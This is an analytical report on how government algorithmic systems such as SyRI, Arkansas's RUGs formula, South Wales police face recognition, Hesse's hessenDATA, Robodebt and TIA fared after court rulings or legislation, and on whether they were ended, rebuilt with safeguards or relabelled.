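In December 2022 the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports and the Dutch investigative programme Argos published their findings on those lists. Their inquiry began with a freedom-of-information request to the city of Utrecht. According to Lighthouse Reports' *The Algorithm Addiction*, Utrecht did not use algorithms to predict welfare fraud citywide, but it took part in a project that did so in Overvecht, a low-income neighbourhood. The reporters found dozens of similar neighbourhoods across the country.

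The documents listed risk indicators such as being a single mother who had a baby while on welfare, or having a partner abroad. Agencies also looked at age, gender, vehicles, debts, and water and electricity use. Some project plans mentioned a risk model that the national benefits authorities used to flag addresses. Lighthouse Reports identified it as the model from the childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities falsely accused thousands of parents of fraud. The newsroom concluded that the government had kept using "a slightly adapted SyRI", and members of the coalition that won the lawsuit agreed.

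Good evidence supports much of this comparison. The steering group, the legal purpose and the type of neighbourhood were the same, and inspectors could still visit people's homes. In Zaandam, near Amsterdam, a mother of three told the reporters that inspectors had gone through her family's laundry and asked whether her husband was having an affair.

The later projects resemble SyRI less in their method. SyRI combined many agencies' files into one linked dataset and scored the result, while in the later projects each agency searched separately and shared addresses. This difference matters for privacy, because the UWV, for example, does not receive everyone's tax records, but it matters less to someone whose address two agencies have flagged.

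The use of the childcare benefits model is the most serious point, but it may have ended by the time the story came out. Pro Facto's *Privacy en non-discriminatie bij samenwerking in de Landelijke Stuurgroep Interventieteams* (2024) reports that the benefits service and the tax authority had not joined any new LSI projects since mid-2021. They were waiting for the finance ministry's data-protection officer to finish reviewing how the LSI processed data.

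An earlier court case involved a resident of Eindhoven who received a home visit after GALOP II selected his address, and who believed the reason was discriminatory. According to Berkhout and colleagues, an appeal court ruled in December 2020 that the municipality could not adequately show why it had chosen his address and so could not rule out discrimination. The SyRI judgment had removed a secret scoring model, but a municipality could still be unable to explain its choices.

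### What the external review found

Carola Schouten, a minister at the social affairs ministry, responded to the reporting by promising an external review. The ministry commissioned Pro Facto, a research firm in Groningen, which finished its report on 18 June 2024. The government published it that November with a letter to parliament, Rijksoverheid's *Kamerbrief over onderzoeken uitgevoerd voor Landelijke Stuurgroep Interventieteams* (2024).

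Pro Facto examined whether the LSI had adequate safeguards, but did not try to establish whether any project had discriminated. The researchers studied four projects in detail, chosen from the ministry's list of 20, and interviewed officials and outside experts. They also held group discussions that included people from the LSI's target population, but none of these people had dealt with the LSI. The review is therefore much better evidence about procedures than about what happens at people's doors.

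It found that the privacy safeguards largely met the requirements of Article 8 and EU data-protection law, and that the agencies generally followed them. Project plans included detailed privacy assessments, access to the shared system was strictly separated, and the agencies deleted personal data within four weeks of a project's end. These are real improvements on some points the court had criticised, particularly the lack of an assessment for each project.

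Pro Facto also disputed the Argos journalists' claim that the government screened whole neighbourhoods, which suggested that every resident was checked. The researchers found no such blanket checks. In one project, the municipality used a combination of two indicators, along with reports that its fraud investigators already had or received during the project. But agencies could also draw up indicators specifically for a project. One municipality selected empty properties with unusual water consumption, which is similar to what Waterproof did in 2005.

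Some agencies had taken steps against discrimination. The SVB and UWV tested their risk profiles statistically and had recently begun checking them for bias. The SVB dropped a profile if it could not justify a difference between groups. One small municipality ran its project across the whole town to avoid singling out a neighbourhood, and a larger one chose a mix of areas. In a project on restaurants and bars, the agencies chose to inform businesses about the rules instead of enforcing them.

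The LSI itself had no procedures specifically for preventing discrimination. Nobody formally tested whether choosing a neighbourhood would disadvantage an ethnic group, or monitored whether one group appeared too often during a project. Officials were more alert to direct discrimination than to neutral-looking criteria with unequal effects.

After the judgment, the agencies also could not see how their partners had selected addresses. Pro Facto pointed out that an agency could, in theory, select an address with a discriminatory algorithm and then submit it with an objective description. The court had criticized a similar lack of transparency in SyRI, whose model outsiders could not inspect.

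According to a footnote in the report, the UWV stopped joining area projects in September 2023 on the advice of its own data-protection officer. The UWV's way of working made people in a selected area more likely to face a check than people a few streets away, which the officer considered unequal treatment. The problem comes from selecting a neighbourhood at all, so better software would not fix it.

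### A pause and its limits

By 2023 the LSI was losing members. The police left because they lacked capacity, though they had not supplied data to it, according to the Ministerie van Sociale Zaken en Werkgelegenheid's *Nota Evaluatie LSI 2023* (2023), a briefing for ministers. That November, ministers told the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, that the remaining partners had agreed on a new statement of goals and core values.

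The same month, the government announced a halt to all neighbourhood-oriented projects against benefit fraud, according to Lighthouse Reports' *Digital profiling of Dutch low income, minority neighbourhoods spirals* (2024). The halt went further than the 2020 judgment because it stopped agencies from selecting people by neighbourhood, whatever software they used.

It was probably meant to be temporary. Follow the Money, one of the newsroom's partners, called it temporary in a headline. Pro Facto saw a draft plan for 2024 to 2027 under which all the agencies were expected to rejoin area projects once they had approved new privacy assessments. But the LSI was also reconsidering whether the neighbourhood approach still fitted its views on enforcement, so the projects might not return in their old form.

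A halt to LSI projects does not cover everything that municipalities do themselves. Lighthouse Reports and its local partners sent information requests to 21 municipalities and found nearly a dozen forms of data-driven profiling in low-income areas. In Breda, at least six profiling projects had focused on the poorest neighbourhood. Some of this work concerned petty crime or businesses instead of benefits, and the reporting does not show that municipalities started it because of the SyRI ruling. The findings are better evidence that the ruling covered little of the profiling in use than that municipalities changed their methods to avoid it.

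### The law that critics called Super SyRI

In April 2020, less than three months after the judgment, the government sent parliament a data-sharing bill that became the Data Processing by Partnerships Act. The lower house passed it that December, but the senate did not approve it until 2024. It took effect on 1 March 2025.

The act gives four existing partnerships a legal basis for combining and analysing personal data:

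- the Financial Expertise Centre, which deals with threats to the financial sector such as money laundering;
- iCOV, which maps criminal and unexplained wealth;
- the regional information and expertise centres, which work against organised crime;
- the care and safety houses, where officials discuss people with complex problems involving both crime and care.

The SyRI coalition called the bill "Super SyRI" because it allowed large-scale data sharing and profiling for a wider range of purposes and with private parties as well as public bodies. The national data-protection authority also strongly opposed the bill and advised the senate in 2021 to reject it.

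The act contains safeguards that SyRI lacked. A person must check the result of an automated analysis before the partnership passes it on, and the partnership must explain the indicators and underlying logic to the public. Committees advise on whether the processing is lawful, and there are regular privacy audits. On paper, the public explanation answers part of the court's criticism about transparency, but it may still be too general to help someone contest a particular result.

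None of the four partnerships is meant for ordinary welfare-fraud checks, and the LSI is not one of them. Benefit fraud could come up in an organised-crime case, for example, but a neighbourhood project against benefit fraud still relies on Section 64 of the SUWI Act. The new act therefore authorises a technique similar to SyRI's in other fields, rather than re-authorising SyRI in the strict sense. The welfare checks did not need a new law because the court had left their legal basis in place.

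### What changed for the people being checked

The before-and-after test gives a mixed result. The right-hand column describes area projects between the judgment and the halt in 2023.

| Point | SyRI | LSI area projects without SyRI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Legal basis | Sections 64 and 65 of the SUWI Act | Section 64 |
| Data | Files from several agencies, linked in one place | Addresses and suspicions that each agency draws from its own files |
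| Selection rule | One secret model with points and a cut-off | Each agency's own criteria, then a match between agencies or the project leaders' judgement |
| Staff | The Inlichtingenbureau and the Labour Inspectorate's analysis unit | Project leaders, usually from or hired by the municipality, and the agencies' inspectors |
| Places | Only "problem districts" | Often similar districts, sometimes a whole town or a mix of areas |
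| Consequence | Possible investigation | Possible investigation, including a home visit |
| Notice to residents | An announcement in the official gazette, sometimes a letter | Often a notice or letter at the start, and a letter at a home visit |
| Chance to object | A request to see the register | A request to the project leader |

The data and the selection rule changed most. The central model is gone, and people now decide which matched addresses to pursue, so that part of the practice belongs in the "ended" category, though human judgement has partly replaced it. The consequence for residents barely changed. They got somewhat better notice but still had little chance of learning why an agency had picked their address.

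"Relabelling" is a poor description of the wider practice, because the LSI had been running neighbourhood projects under its own name since 2003, mostly without SyRI, and continued to do so after the judgment. The claimants wanted to stop opaque profiling of poor neighbourhoods, but the provisions they defeated covered only one way of doing it.

The privacy rules make it almost impossible to check whether the later method would flag the same addresses as SyRI. The state had to destroy SyRI's project data within about two years, and the LSI deletes its project data within four weeks of finishing a project. An evaluator would need to collect anonymous counts before the data are deleted, such as how many addresses each agency submitted, how many led to a visit and how many visits uncovered fraud.

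## How the grounds of a ruling shape what comes next

The Hague court's objections to SyRI left the Dutch government free to rebuild the system with better safeguards, and many rulings leave a similar opening. A simple hypothesis is that a system returns once its owner fixes the defect that led a court to halt it, but tends to end if its central operation is unlawful.

A defect is curable if the owner can fix it and keep the system doing much the same work. Suppose the council in the Lantern example had bought the program without holding a required public consultation. It could hold the consultation and switch Lantern back on. But if the law allowed suspensions only on proof of fraud, a consultation would not fix the defect, because a low water reading does not prove fraud.

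Cases from Arkansas, South Wales, Hesse and Australia cover most of the range between those two. They can illustrate how the hypothesis fails, but they can't be used to estimate how often it does.

### A defective notice in Arkansas

Arkansas pays for carers who help disabled and frail elderly people on Medicaid with tasks such as dressing and bathing. For about 17 years, nurses used their own judgement to set each person's weekly hours, commonly up to 56, according to Midpage, a legal research site. In January 2016 the state merged two programmes into one, ARChoices, and began using an algorithm called Resource Utilization Groups (RUGs) to set the hours. The Arkansas Department of Human Services explains in *Court Ordered Information* that the federal Medicaid agency had approved ARChoices on the understanding that the state would use an objective tool.

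An assessor recorded the person's condition in a standard assessment. RUGs used the results to place the person in a tier, and each tier had a fixed number of hours. A nurse who thought someone needed more help than the tier allowed could no longer add hours.

Seven recipients sued in January 2017. They alleged that the switch had cut hours by an average of 43%, according to the summary in Justia's *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood (Majority)*. Midpage lists harms that include going without food, staying in soiled clothing, missing treatments and a higher risk of falls.

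Those harms helped the seven get a temporary order, which the Arkansas Supreme Court upheld in November 2017. Judge Wendell Griffen made the final ruling on 14 May 2018 on procedural grounds, so he did not have to decide whether the hours were enough to live on. State law requires an agency to give notice before it adopts a rule, and the department's notice had not explained the change of method. Griffen barred the department from using RUGs to allocate hours to anyone in the state until it had properly adopted the rule.

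Within days, the department proposed an emergency rule to cure the defect, and a legislative committee approved it the same week, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *DHS to appeal ban on formula; algorithm pared home-based care* (2018). Emergency rules do not need public notice, and the department gave none, although missing notice was the defect the court had found. Griffen again ordered the department to stop using the algorithm in the programme, which served about 8,800 people, the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *Judge: End care-hours setup* (2018) reported. He then suspended the emergency rule and found the department in contempt of court, according to the Associated Press (2018).

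The state could not easily go back to relying on nurses either. An official at the federal Medicaid agency, the state's main funder, wrote that the state could not use nurse discretion to allocate hours and that the agency had approved no alternative to the algorithm, the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette reported. Because the judge had ruled out the algorithm for the time being, any lawful replacement was likely to be another formula.

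In April 2019 the state Supreme Court overturned the contempt finding. Chief Justice Dan Kemp dissented, writing that the department "appears to have circumvented the circuit court's May 14 order" by turning to the legislature, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette.

By then the state had moved to a different method. From January 2019 a contractor (Optum, the company that ran ALERT) carried out an independent assessment to help decide who qualified. A nurse then worked out the hours from the Task and Hour Standards, a document that allots minutes to tasks such as bathing according to how much help the person needs.

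The main advantage for recipients is that they can dispute the time allotted to each task. Someone who gets 15 minutes for a bath can show that it takes 30, whereas someone in a RUGs tier could dispute only the total. It is harder to tell whether people got more care, because the monthly counts of assessments that Griffen made the department publish do not include anyone's hours. Some people also lost the service altogether. In *Elder v. Gillespie* (2022), a federal appeals court considered a suit by disabled people who said the state's letters had not properly explained why it found them ineligible after the 2019 change.

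Arkansas stopped using the tiers, but its nurses did not regain their old discretion. The case best fits "rebuilt with safeguards", though a formula that is easier to explain can still allot too little care.

### Police cameras in South Wales

South Wales Police began testing live face recognition in 2017. A camera films a crowd, and software compares each face with a watchlist. If the software finds a match, an officer looks at the two images and decides whether to approach the person. Otherwise, the software deletes the face almost at once.

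The Court of Appeal's *Press Summary* (2020) estimates that the police scanned around 500,000 faces over about 50 deployments, an average of 10,000 per deployment. The watchlists held 400 to 800 people, so the cameras scanned between 12 and 25 faces for every person on a list. Under its own procedure, the force could have at most one false alert per 1,000 faces, or ten at an average deployment.

Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, was near the cameras twice in Cardiff, once on a shopping street and once outside a defence exhibition. He was not on a watchlist. He lost in the lower court, but in August 2020 the Court of Appeal allowed his appeal on three of five grounds.

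The most important ground in *R (Bridges) -v- CC South Wales & ors* (2020) was that the rules left too much to individual officers. The judges identified a "who question", about who could be put on the watchlist, and a "where question", about where the cameras could be used. They accepted wanted suspects and vulnerable people as objective categories, but the watchlist could also include "persons where intelligence is required", which could mean anyone who interested the police. Nothing in the force's documents limited where it could put the cameras. The judges held that rules this loose did not provide the basis in law that the right to private life requires.

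The other two grounds were similar. The force's data-protection assessment was deficient because it assumed there was no breach of privacy rights. The force had also breached its equality duty by failing to take reasonable steps to find out whether the software was biased by race or sex, though the judges noted that there was no clear evidence of bias.

The judges rejected Bridges's argument that the scanning was disproportionate. They found the potential benefits great and the effect on him minor, and they added that a negligible effect does not gain weight because many other people experience it. They declined to design the missing policies and accepted that a police force could write them locally. Bridges obtained only a declaration, and the police did not appeal. *Judgment in Bridges* (2020), a commentary by the barristers at Deka Chambers, called the outcome "a narrow victory".

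New guidance and testing addressed the defects identified in the ruling. In March 2022 the College of Policing, which sets professional standards in England and Wales, published guidance on who could go on a watchlist and how to choose locations. In 2023 the National Physical Laboratory tested the software the South Wales and London forces were using. At the match setting the forces used, it found no statistically significant difference in accuracy by race or sex, though a looser setting produced more false matches for Black people.

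Police use of live face recognition has since grown far beyond the original trial. In November 2026 Avon and Somerset Police (2026) announced a first deployment in Bath with equipment and expertise borrowed from South Wales Police. The Metropolitan Police planned to extend its use to the West End and Soho, and critics accused the police of "rushing ahead" without regulation, according to Computer Weekly's *Met pushes ahead with major facial-recognition expansion* (2026). The government has spent £11 million to triple the number of camera vans.

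Parliament has not yet passed a law specifically on police facial recognition. The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) calls the existing requirements a "vast patchwork" and promises such a law, along with a watchdog that could ask a court to stop a force from using the technology. Under the planned law, police could use the cameras only where officers believe wanted people may be present. The judges gave nearly the same condition in 2020 as an example of what the South Wales rules lacked.

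The ruling also gives this growth only limited support. The judges found two deployments proportionate in their effect on one man, and they refused to consider the possibility that police might later connect the software to a national camera network. *Bridges* did not settle whether the use of fixed cameras, which London police piloted in Croydon from October 2025 to March 2026, is proportionate.

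### Police data analysis in Hesse

Police in the German state of Hesse use a platform called hessenDATA, which the US company Palantir adapted from its Gotham software. It links previously separate databases so that officers can search them together and see connections between people, places and events. The police used it thousands of times a year.

In February 2023 the Federal Constitutional Court ruled on the laws authorising this kind of analysis in Hesse and Hamburg. According to its press release, *Legislation in Hesse and Hamburg regarding automated data analysis* (2023), the laws allowed police to analyse nearly unlimited data by nearly any method, including self-learning systems, to prevent serious crimes. Police could build a full profile of a person "with just one click". For a power that broad, the court required an identifiable danger to something as important as life or liberty,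 but the laws required much less.

Hesse's police argued that they were stricter in practice than the law required. They ran an analysis only when they suspected that someone had already committed a crime and might commit similar ones. The court held that this was still not enough, and it judged the law by what it permitted rather than by what the police or their software currently did.

The court did not rule on a separate power to analyse data to avert dangers, because it found the complaints about that power inadmissible. It held that automated analysis can be constitutional in principle and explained at length how a legislature could make it so.

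The method is a sliding scale. If the law does not limit the data or techniques, the police need an identifiable danger to a particularly weighty interest. If it does limit them, the police may act to prevent less serious crimes, or act at an earlier stage to protect the most important interests. If the analysis reveals only what officers could realistically have found by hand, though more slowly, it may be enough that they respect the purpose for which they collected the data.

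Hamburg had never used its power, and the court struck down the provision. Hesse was already running hessenDATA, so the court let it continue until 30 September 2023 on strict conditions. Officers needed specific facts pointing to a particularly serious crime and had to expect similar crimes that would endanger life or the state. They also had to justify each use in writing and leave out information from the most intrusive surveillance, such as bugged homes and phone taps.

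Hesse's parliament amended the section in June 2023, three months before the deadline. The Humanistische Union, a civil-liberties group, objected in an open letter (*Offener Brief der Humanistischen Union an die Abgeordneten des Hessischen Landtags*) that the governing Christian Democrats and Greens had pushed the new text through too fast for outside groups to comment. The parliament changed the police law again in December 2024. By May 2025 the Greens' parliamentary group, Bündnis 90/Die Grünen im Hessischen Landtag, was itself challenging the section in the state's constitutional court (*Normenkontrollantrag*, 2025).

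The Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte (GFF), the group behind the original lawsuit, filed a new complaint in June 2024. According to GFF's *Information and resources on automated data analysis*, the revised law left essential rules to the police instead of setting clear boundaries. In *Stellungnahme des Chaos Computer Clubs an das Bundesverfassungsgericht zur automatisierten Datenanalyse*, Kurz, Leibfarth and Marx (2026) gave the court the view of a hackers' association on the revised law, including its openness to different methods and how difficult the software is to audit. The case is still pending.

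The ruling also had an effect outside the two states. In *Neues Spiel, neues Glück*, Bäuerle (2026) describes a wave of federal and state bills to authorise similar analysis. He notes that the court had asked for repairs instead of abolition in nearly three dozen earlier decisions on the security services' use of information, so legislators knew what to expect. On the day of the judgment, Bavaria's interior minister announced that he would use it to prepare a legal basis for his state's system, according to Euro Security's *Herrmann* (2023). GFF reports that the Bavarian police nevertheless used the system for at least a year without a legal basis.

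Legal scholars disagree about how much is still wrong with the laws, though several think legislators used the court's permission but neglected the limits. Bergemann and Kinz (2026), in *Die Analyse vergisst nichts*, find it hard to understand why lawmakers have made so little use of the options the court gave them, especially restricting which databases are included. Botta (2026), in *Verfassungswidrige Superdatenbank*, objects that the police copy data on suspects, victims, witnesses and bystanders into a permanent pool before anyone runs a search. He argues that the laws are unconstitutional for that reason alone, because they limit neither what goes into the pool nor how long it stays there.

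In late 2026 the police in Hesse, Bavaria, Baden-Württemberg and North Rhine-Westphalia were using Palantir's software. North Rhine-Westphalia will switch to the German company Celonis when its contract ends in October 2027 (Monroy, 2026, *One of four German states ends Palantir contract*). Hesse's licence is also due to expire in 2027 (n-tv, 2026, *Debatte über Polizei-Software "Hessendata" wieder im Fokus*), and the state's interior minister has said he is willing to leave Palantir (Rath, 2026, *Der „Einstieg in den Ausstieg“ von Palantir*).

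North Rhine-Westphalia's change of supplier has more to do with dependence on a controversial American company than with the 2023 ruling. Tom Jennissen of the civil rights group Digital Society told a newspaper that "the core problem is automated data processing", which a new supplier would not change. If Celonis links the same databases for the same purposes, the practice will continue with a different product.

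### How Robodebt created debts

Robodebt is the popular name for a scheme that the Australian government ran from 2015 to 2019 to recover welfare overpayments. A person's benefit depends on their income in each fortnight, but the tax office held annual figures from employers. The government divided the annual figure by 26 to get a fortnightly average, compared it with what the person had reported, and asked them to explain any gap. If they did not reply or could not find old payslips, the government used the average to calculate a debt.

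In a simplified example, a woman earns $2,000 a fortnight from her job for the first half of a year and claims benefit for the second half. The full benefit is $500 a fortnight. She can earn $150 a fortnight before the benefit falls, and each extra dollar reduces it by 50 cents.

| | 13 fortnights in work | 13 fortnights on benefit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Actual income per fortnight | $2,000 | $0 |
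| Averaged income per fortnight | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Benefit she received | $0 | $500 |
| Correct benefit | $0 | $500 |
| Benefit according to the average | Not claimed | $75 |
| Apparent overpayment | $0 | $425 |

Her annual income is $26,000, which averages $1,000 a fortnight. At that income, her benefit would be 500 − 0.5 × (1,000 − 150) = $75. The scheme would calculate that she had been overpaid $425 in each of 13 fortnights and owed $5,525, although she owes nothing. A 10% penalty, which the government added to many debts, would bring the bill to $6,077.50.

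Averaging works if income is the same every fortnight, but many people on benefits have irregular work. Averaging can also hide a real debt. Someone who earns $300 one fortnight and nothing the next averages $150, just under the point where the benefit starts to fall, even though she should have received less in the fortnights she worked.

The government conceded the point in the case of Deanna Amato, a local government worker. It had demanded $2,754 from her and taken her tax refund. On 27 November 2019 the Federal Court, in orders both sides had agreed to, declared the demand invalid because averaged tax data could not satisfy a decision-maker that she owed the debt. The penalty and the seizure of her refund also had no legal basis, and the government had to pay her interest on the money.

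The orders bound the government only in Amato's case, but the reasoning applied to every debt based on averaging alone. Eight days before the orders, the government had announced that it would stop raising debts that way. In May 2020 it promised refunds.

*Prygodicz v Commonwealth (No 2)* (2021), the Federal Court decision approving a class action settlement, records that the government unlawfully claimed at least $1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about $751 million from 381,000 of them. The government repaid the money, dropped the remaining claims and paid $112 million in compensation, including legal costs. In September 2025 it agreed to pay another $475 million after the claimants argued that new evidence justified more.

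Much of that evidence came from the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry that reported in July 2023. Commissioner Catherine Holmes called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". She found that government lawyers had advised in 2014 that averaging did not fit the legislation. Officials had recognised that the plan would need a change in the law, but the proposal to cabinet stated that it would not. The inquiry heard from the mothers of two young men who had killed themselves after receiving debts. Holmes made 57 recommendations and referred some people for possible civil or criminal action.

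Data matching continues. Since December 2020, income has counted under the law when the employer pays it instead of when the person earns it. Employers report wages to the tax office each payday, and the welfare agency uses those figures to fill in part of a claimant's fortnightly report, which the claimant then checks. For older periods, the agency needs evidence such as payslips or bank statements. An overpayment still creates a debt, but the calculation now starts from wages in the relevant fortnight. Averaging as Robodebt used it has ended, while debt checking as a whole was rebuilt on better data.

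### Where the hypothesis fits and fails

South Wales and Hesse fit the pattern well, because in both places the judges accepted the central activity but objected to missing limits, and the police were soon using the same kind of tool under new rules. Income averaging under Robodebt fits too, because a better letter or privacy assessment would not have made an annual average proof of what someone earned in a given fortnight.

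Arkansas fits this pattern only in part. A missing notice is among the easiest defects to fix, and the department clearly wanted to keep its algorithm. But the judge blocked the shortcut it chose, and by the time the dispute ended, the department was using a different formula. A ruling based on a fixable defect can apparently still end the use of a particular tool if the fix takes long enough for the owner to find another one.

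SyRI is a clearer exception, since its defects could have been fixed and the Dutch government dropped it anyway. The grounds of a ruling determine what a system's owner may do next, but they are a poor guide to whether the owner will make the effort. The police in Hesse were running thousands of searches a year, so they had a stronger reason to fix their system than the Dutch ministry did.

When a system's core is unlawful because it breaks an ordinary statute, as Robodebt's did, a parliament can rewrite the statute. Australia's parliament did this for a related method called income apportionment. For years, when a payslip covered parts of two benefit fortnights, the welfare agency spread the pay evenly over the days. In 2023 the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the government, found that this had been unlawful before December 2020. In 2025 parliament made it lawful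 retrospectively and offered affected people payments of up to $600.

Apportionment is much more defensible than averaging over a year, because it starts from real payslips and its errors are usually smaller. Still, its legal defect was in the calculation itself, and legislation fixed that defect. Averaging probably ended for good because it was so inaccurate, the refunds were so large and better wage data had become available, as well as because it was illegal.

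Hesse's parliament has less freedom than Australia's because it can write a new police law but cannot lower the constitutional standard, so the ruling constrains every later version of the law. To predict what follows a ruling, it therefore helps to know who can change the rule that the system broke and how badly the owner wants the system back.

### Whether a cured system is still the old practice

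Critics can make a good case that a cure amounts to relabelling if it leaves the people who brought the case in the same position as before. Ed Bridges could walk down the same street in Cardiff today and have his face scanned again, because the new rules cover who is on the watchlist and which streets are chosen, but do not exempt passers-by. GFF warns that in Hesse, an accident witness whose name is in a police file can still turn up in an analysis.

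On the other view, the owners did what the courts asked. The Court of Appeal held that scanning Bridges was proportionate, so it makes little sense to count further scanning as evasion. The German court in effect explained how to write a valid law. Neither court tried to abolish the technology, unlike the US cities that banned their own departments from using face recognition. The limits can also matter a great deal to some people. Under a tight watchlist rule, the police should no longer list a peaceful activist merely because he interests them, or stop him because of an alert.

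The second view is more persuasive for South Wales, at least as a description of the ruling. The force kept the name, the office and the purpose, and it did not hide that it was continuing. "Re-authorised" is therefore more accurate than "relabelled", and "rebuilt with safeguards" is fair to the extent that officers follow the new rules. People who object to mass scanning have a real complaint, but it is about what the court allowed.

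Hesse is a more doubtful case, because the dispute is over whether the legislature supplied the limits at all. Police records could help settle it. From February 2023, officers had to justify each use of the old power in writing, under conditions the court had set. If searches fell sharply in those months and climbed back once the new law took effect, that would suggest the law had restored much of what the court had restricted.

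## Naming a system and its successors in a statute

A court rules on the system in front of it, and the owner can often replace that system with a different one. A legislature can try to cover the replacement in advance with a successor clause. The US Congress did this in 2003, when it cut off funding for Total Information Awareness (TIA), the Pentagon data-mining programme. It did so again in 2024, when it required the Chinese company ByteDance to give up control of the video app TikTok in the United States or have the app lose access to American app stores and hosting companies. Important parts of TIA continued under other names, and ByteDance still licenses TikTok's recommendation algorithm to the app's new American operator. Weak successor wording was not the main reason for either outcome.

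### The text that cut off TIA

Soon after the 11 September 2001 attacks, John Poindexter, a former national security adviser to Ronald Reagan, and Brian Sharkey, a defence contractor, proposed software that would search government databases and personal records for signs of a coming terrorist attack. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, opened an Information Awareness Office in 2002 and put Poindexter in charge. By the end of that year, the Total Information Awareness (TIA) programme had agreed to fund 26 projects, including a study of recognising people by their walk, according to IEEE Spectrum's *TIA Is Dead--Long Live TIA*. All the projects were still research, so Congress was mostly trying to stop a practice before it began.

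The ban is section 8131 of the defence appropriations act for 2004, printed in the Congressional Record's *Conference Report on H.R. 2658, Department of Defense Appropriations Act, 2004* (2003). Its definition of the programme covers most of the ways an agency might keep a cancelled system. It lists both of the programme's names, because the Pentagon had already changed "Total" to "Terrorism". It also includes "any successor program", whether funded by DARPA or any other part of the federal government, and the individual components that DARPA developed, so an agency could not avoid the ban by splitting TIA into parts.

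A definition that covers components can include harmless work, such as translation software. To avoid this, the members of Congress who negotiated the final text named the projects that could stay at DARPA and stated that these were not components of TIA. IEEE Spectrum counted eight such projects, mostly in language processing and wargaming, with a requested budget of $51.2 million. All the TIA programmes together would have cost about $169 million in 2004.

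Section 8131 had no wording extending it beyond the fiscal year, so it presumably lapsed at the end of September 2004 unless Congress renewed it. Government Executive's *Congress funds Defense, kills Terrorism Information Awareness* nevertheless reported that the bill "permanently kills" the programme.

The sentence that imposed the ban also exempted a programme of "processing, analysis, and collaboration tools for counterterrorism foreign intelligence". A classified annex described the programme, and the National Foreign Intelligence Program, the intelligence agencies' secret budget, paid for it. The next subsection allowed agencies to deploy these tools only in lawful military operations abroad, or in lawful foreign intelligence work conducted "wholly overseas, or wholly against non-United States citizens".

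Those limits applied to deployment, so agencies could develop and test the tools without meeting them. The wording about non-citizens also has no geographical limit, so it seems to allow lawful foreign intelligence work against, say, a Canadian living in Ohio, although IEEE Spectrum read the law as barring all domestic use.

### Basketball and Topsail

In February 2006, Shane Harris reported in National Journal that two of TIA's most important parts had moved to the Advanced Research and Development Activity (ARDA), a research office at the headquarters of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications.

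The first was the prototype that tied TIA's tools together. In 2002, Hicks & Associates, a consulting firm where Sharkey was an executive, had won a $19 million contract to build it. After Congress acted, Sharkey wrote to subcontractors that a new sponsor had come forward and that they would now call the work "Basketball". Another employee reminded staff to refer to TIA as terminated. A Defense Department document showed that Basketball had funding until at least September 2004 and described it in the same words as the original TIA contract.

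The second part, Genoa II, was software to help analysts and officials foresee terrorist attacks. It became Topsail. In October 2005 the contractor SAIC, which owned Hicks & Associates, received $3.7 million for Topsail, and the announcement repeated the old description of Genoa II almost word for word. By the time Harris published, Topsail was being cancelled for lack of funds, according to an Air Force spokesman.

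Harris relied partly on anonymous sources, but the emails, contracts and matching descriptions make the link convincing. A new sponsor relabelled the work and used some of the same contractors, although the work involved research and not decisions about people. Other parts of TIA did end. DARPA lost the office, and Congress defunded LifeLog, a planned digital diary of everything a person said and did, and the study of how people walk.

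The move also removed some safeguards. *"TIA," NSA* (2006), an article on Military.com about Harris's later reporting, says that ARDA dropped a multimillion-dollar effort to build privacy protection and abandoned audit trails that would have permanently recorded any abuse by users. The experimental network where agencies tested the tools was also renamed the Research Development and Experimental Collaboration.

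### Evasion or permission

Congress seems to have banned TIA and re-authorised part of it in the same sentence. The carve-out for "processing, analysis, and collaboration tools" probably made Basketball's move to ARDA lawful, because Basketball was software that helped teams of intelligence analysts anticipate attacks, and ARDA worked for the intelligence agencies. Without the carve-out, Basketball would have been a clear violation, since it was a DARPA component and another part of the government was paying for it.

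In an interview, Democracy Now!'s *Total Information Awareness Lives On Inside the National Security Agency*, Harris called the intelligence budget "sort of a loophole". But the loophole was reported openly. Two days after the negotiators' report appeared, Secrecy News' *TIA Terminated, But NIMD Lives On* (2003) reported that comparable data mining would continue and quoted Senator Daniel Inouye defending the decision. Inouye said the surviving classified programmes had all the civil-liberties safeguards of the foreign intelligence budget. David Sobel of the Electronic Privacy Information Center warned in IEEE Spectrum that the ban would drive data mining "underground".

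Senator Ron Wyden, who had led the campaign against TIA, also knew about the exemption. He told Government Executive that it meant law-abiding Americans would not be spied on at home. But he apparently did not know which projects it covered. At a 2006 Senate hearing, he asked three intelligence chiefs whether Poindexter's projects were "going on somewhere else". Two said they did not know. The third, General Michael Hayden, who had recently run the NSA, offered to answer in closed session.

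The legal assessment could still change if the annex described something narrower than Basketball and Topsail, or if the money came from a different budget. No one can check either point without access to the classified annex and accounts. The new names are weak evidence of a violation, because the successor clause made names legally irrelevant. But they hid the projects from the public and perhaps from some of the legislators who had voted on them.

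It is also unclear whether the deployment limits worked. Robert Popp, Poindexter's former deputy, said the NSA had not used TIA tools for domestic eavesdropping as part of his research, but he could not speak for what the agency did separately. The documents Harris obtained showed no such use.

### How the 2024 Act defines TikTok

The Protecting Americans from Foreign Adversary Controlled Applications Act, reproduced in the U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade*, prohibits app stores and hosting companies from distributing, maintaining or updating TikTok in the United States. It does not punish people for using the app. Companies face a maximum penalty of $5,000 per user, so a store that supplied the app to all 170 million American users could in theory owe $850 billion.

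The Act names ByteDance and TikTok. It also covers any entity that either company owns or controls, and their subsidiaries and successors if a foreign adversary controls them. Because the Act applies to every app these companies operate, ByteDance could not have escaped it by relaunching TikTok under another name. An earlier House bill, the *Protecting Americans from Foreign Adversary Controlled Applications Act*, referred in its long title to "any successor application or service". The enacted definition depends on the company instead of the product, so a successor company falls outside that clause once it is free of foreign control.

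A company counts as foreign-controlled if it is based in an adversary country, if people or companies from there own at least 20% of it, or if it is subject to their direction or control. The President can use the same test to add other apps that let users share content and have more than a million monthly users. He must first give public notice, find a significant threat to national security, and send Congress a public report with a classified annex at least 30 days ahead. The Act exempts services mainly for product, business or travel reviews.

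The designation power is also a useful backup in a law that names a company. If a court had found it invalid to apply the Act to TikTok by name, the President could still have designated TikTok through the general procedure.

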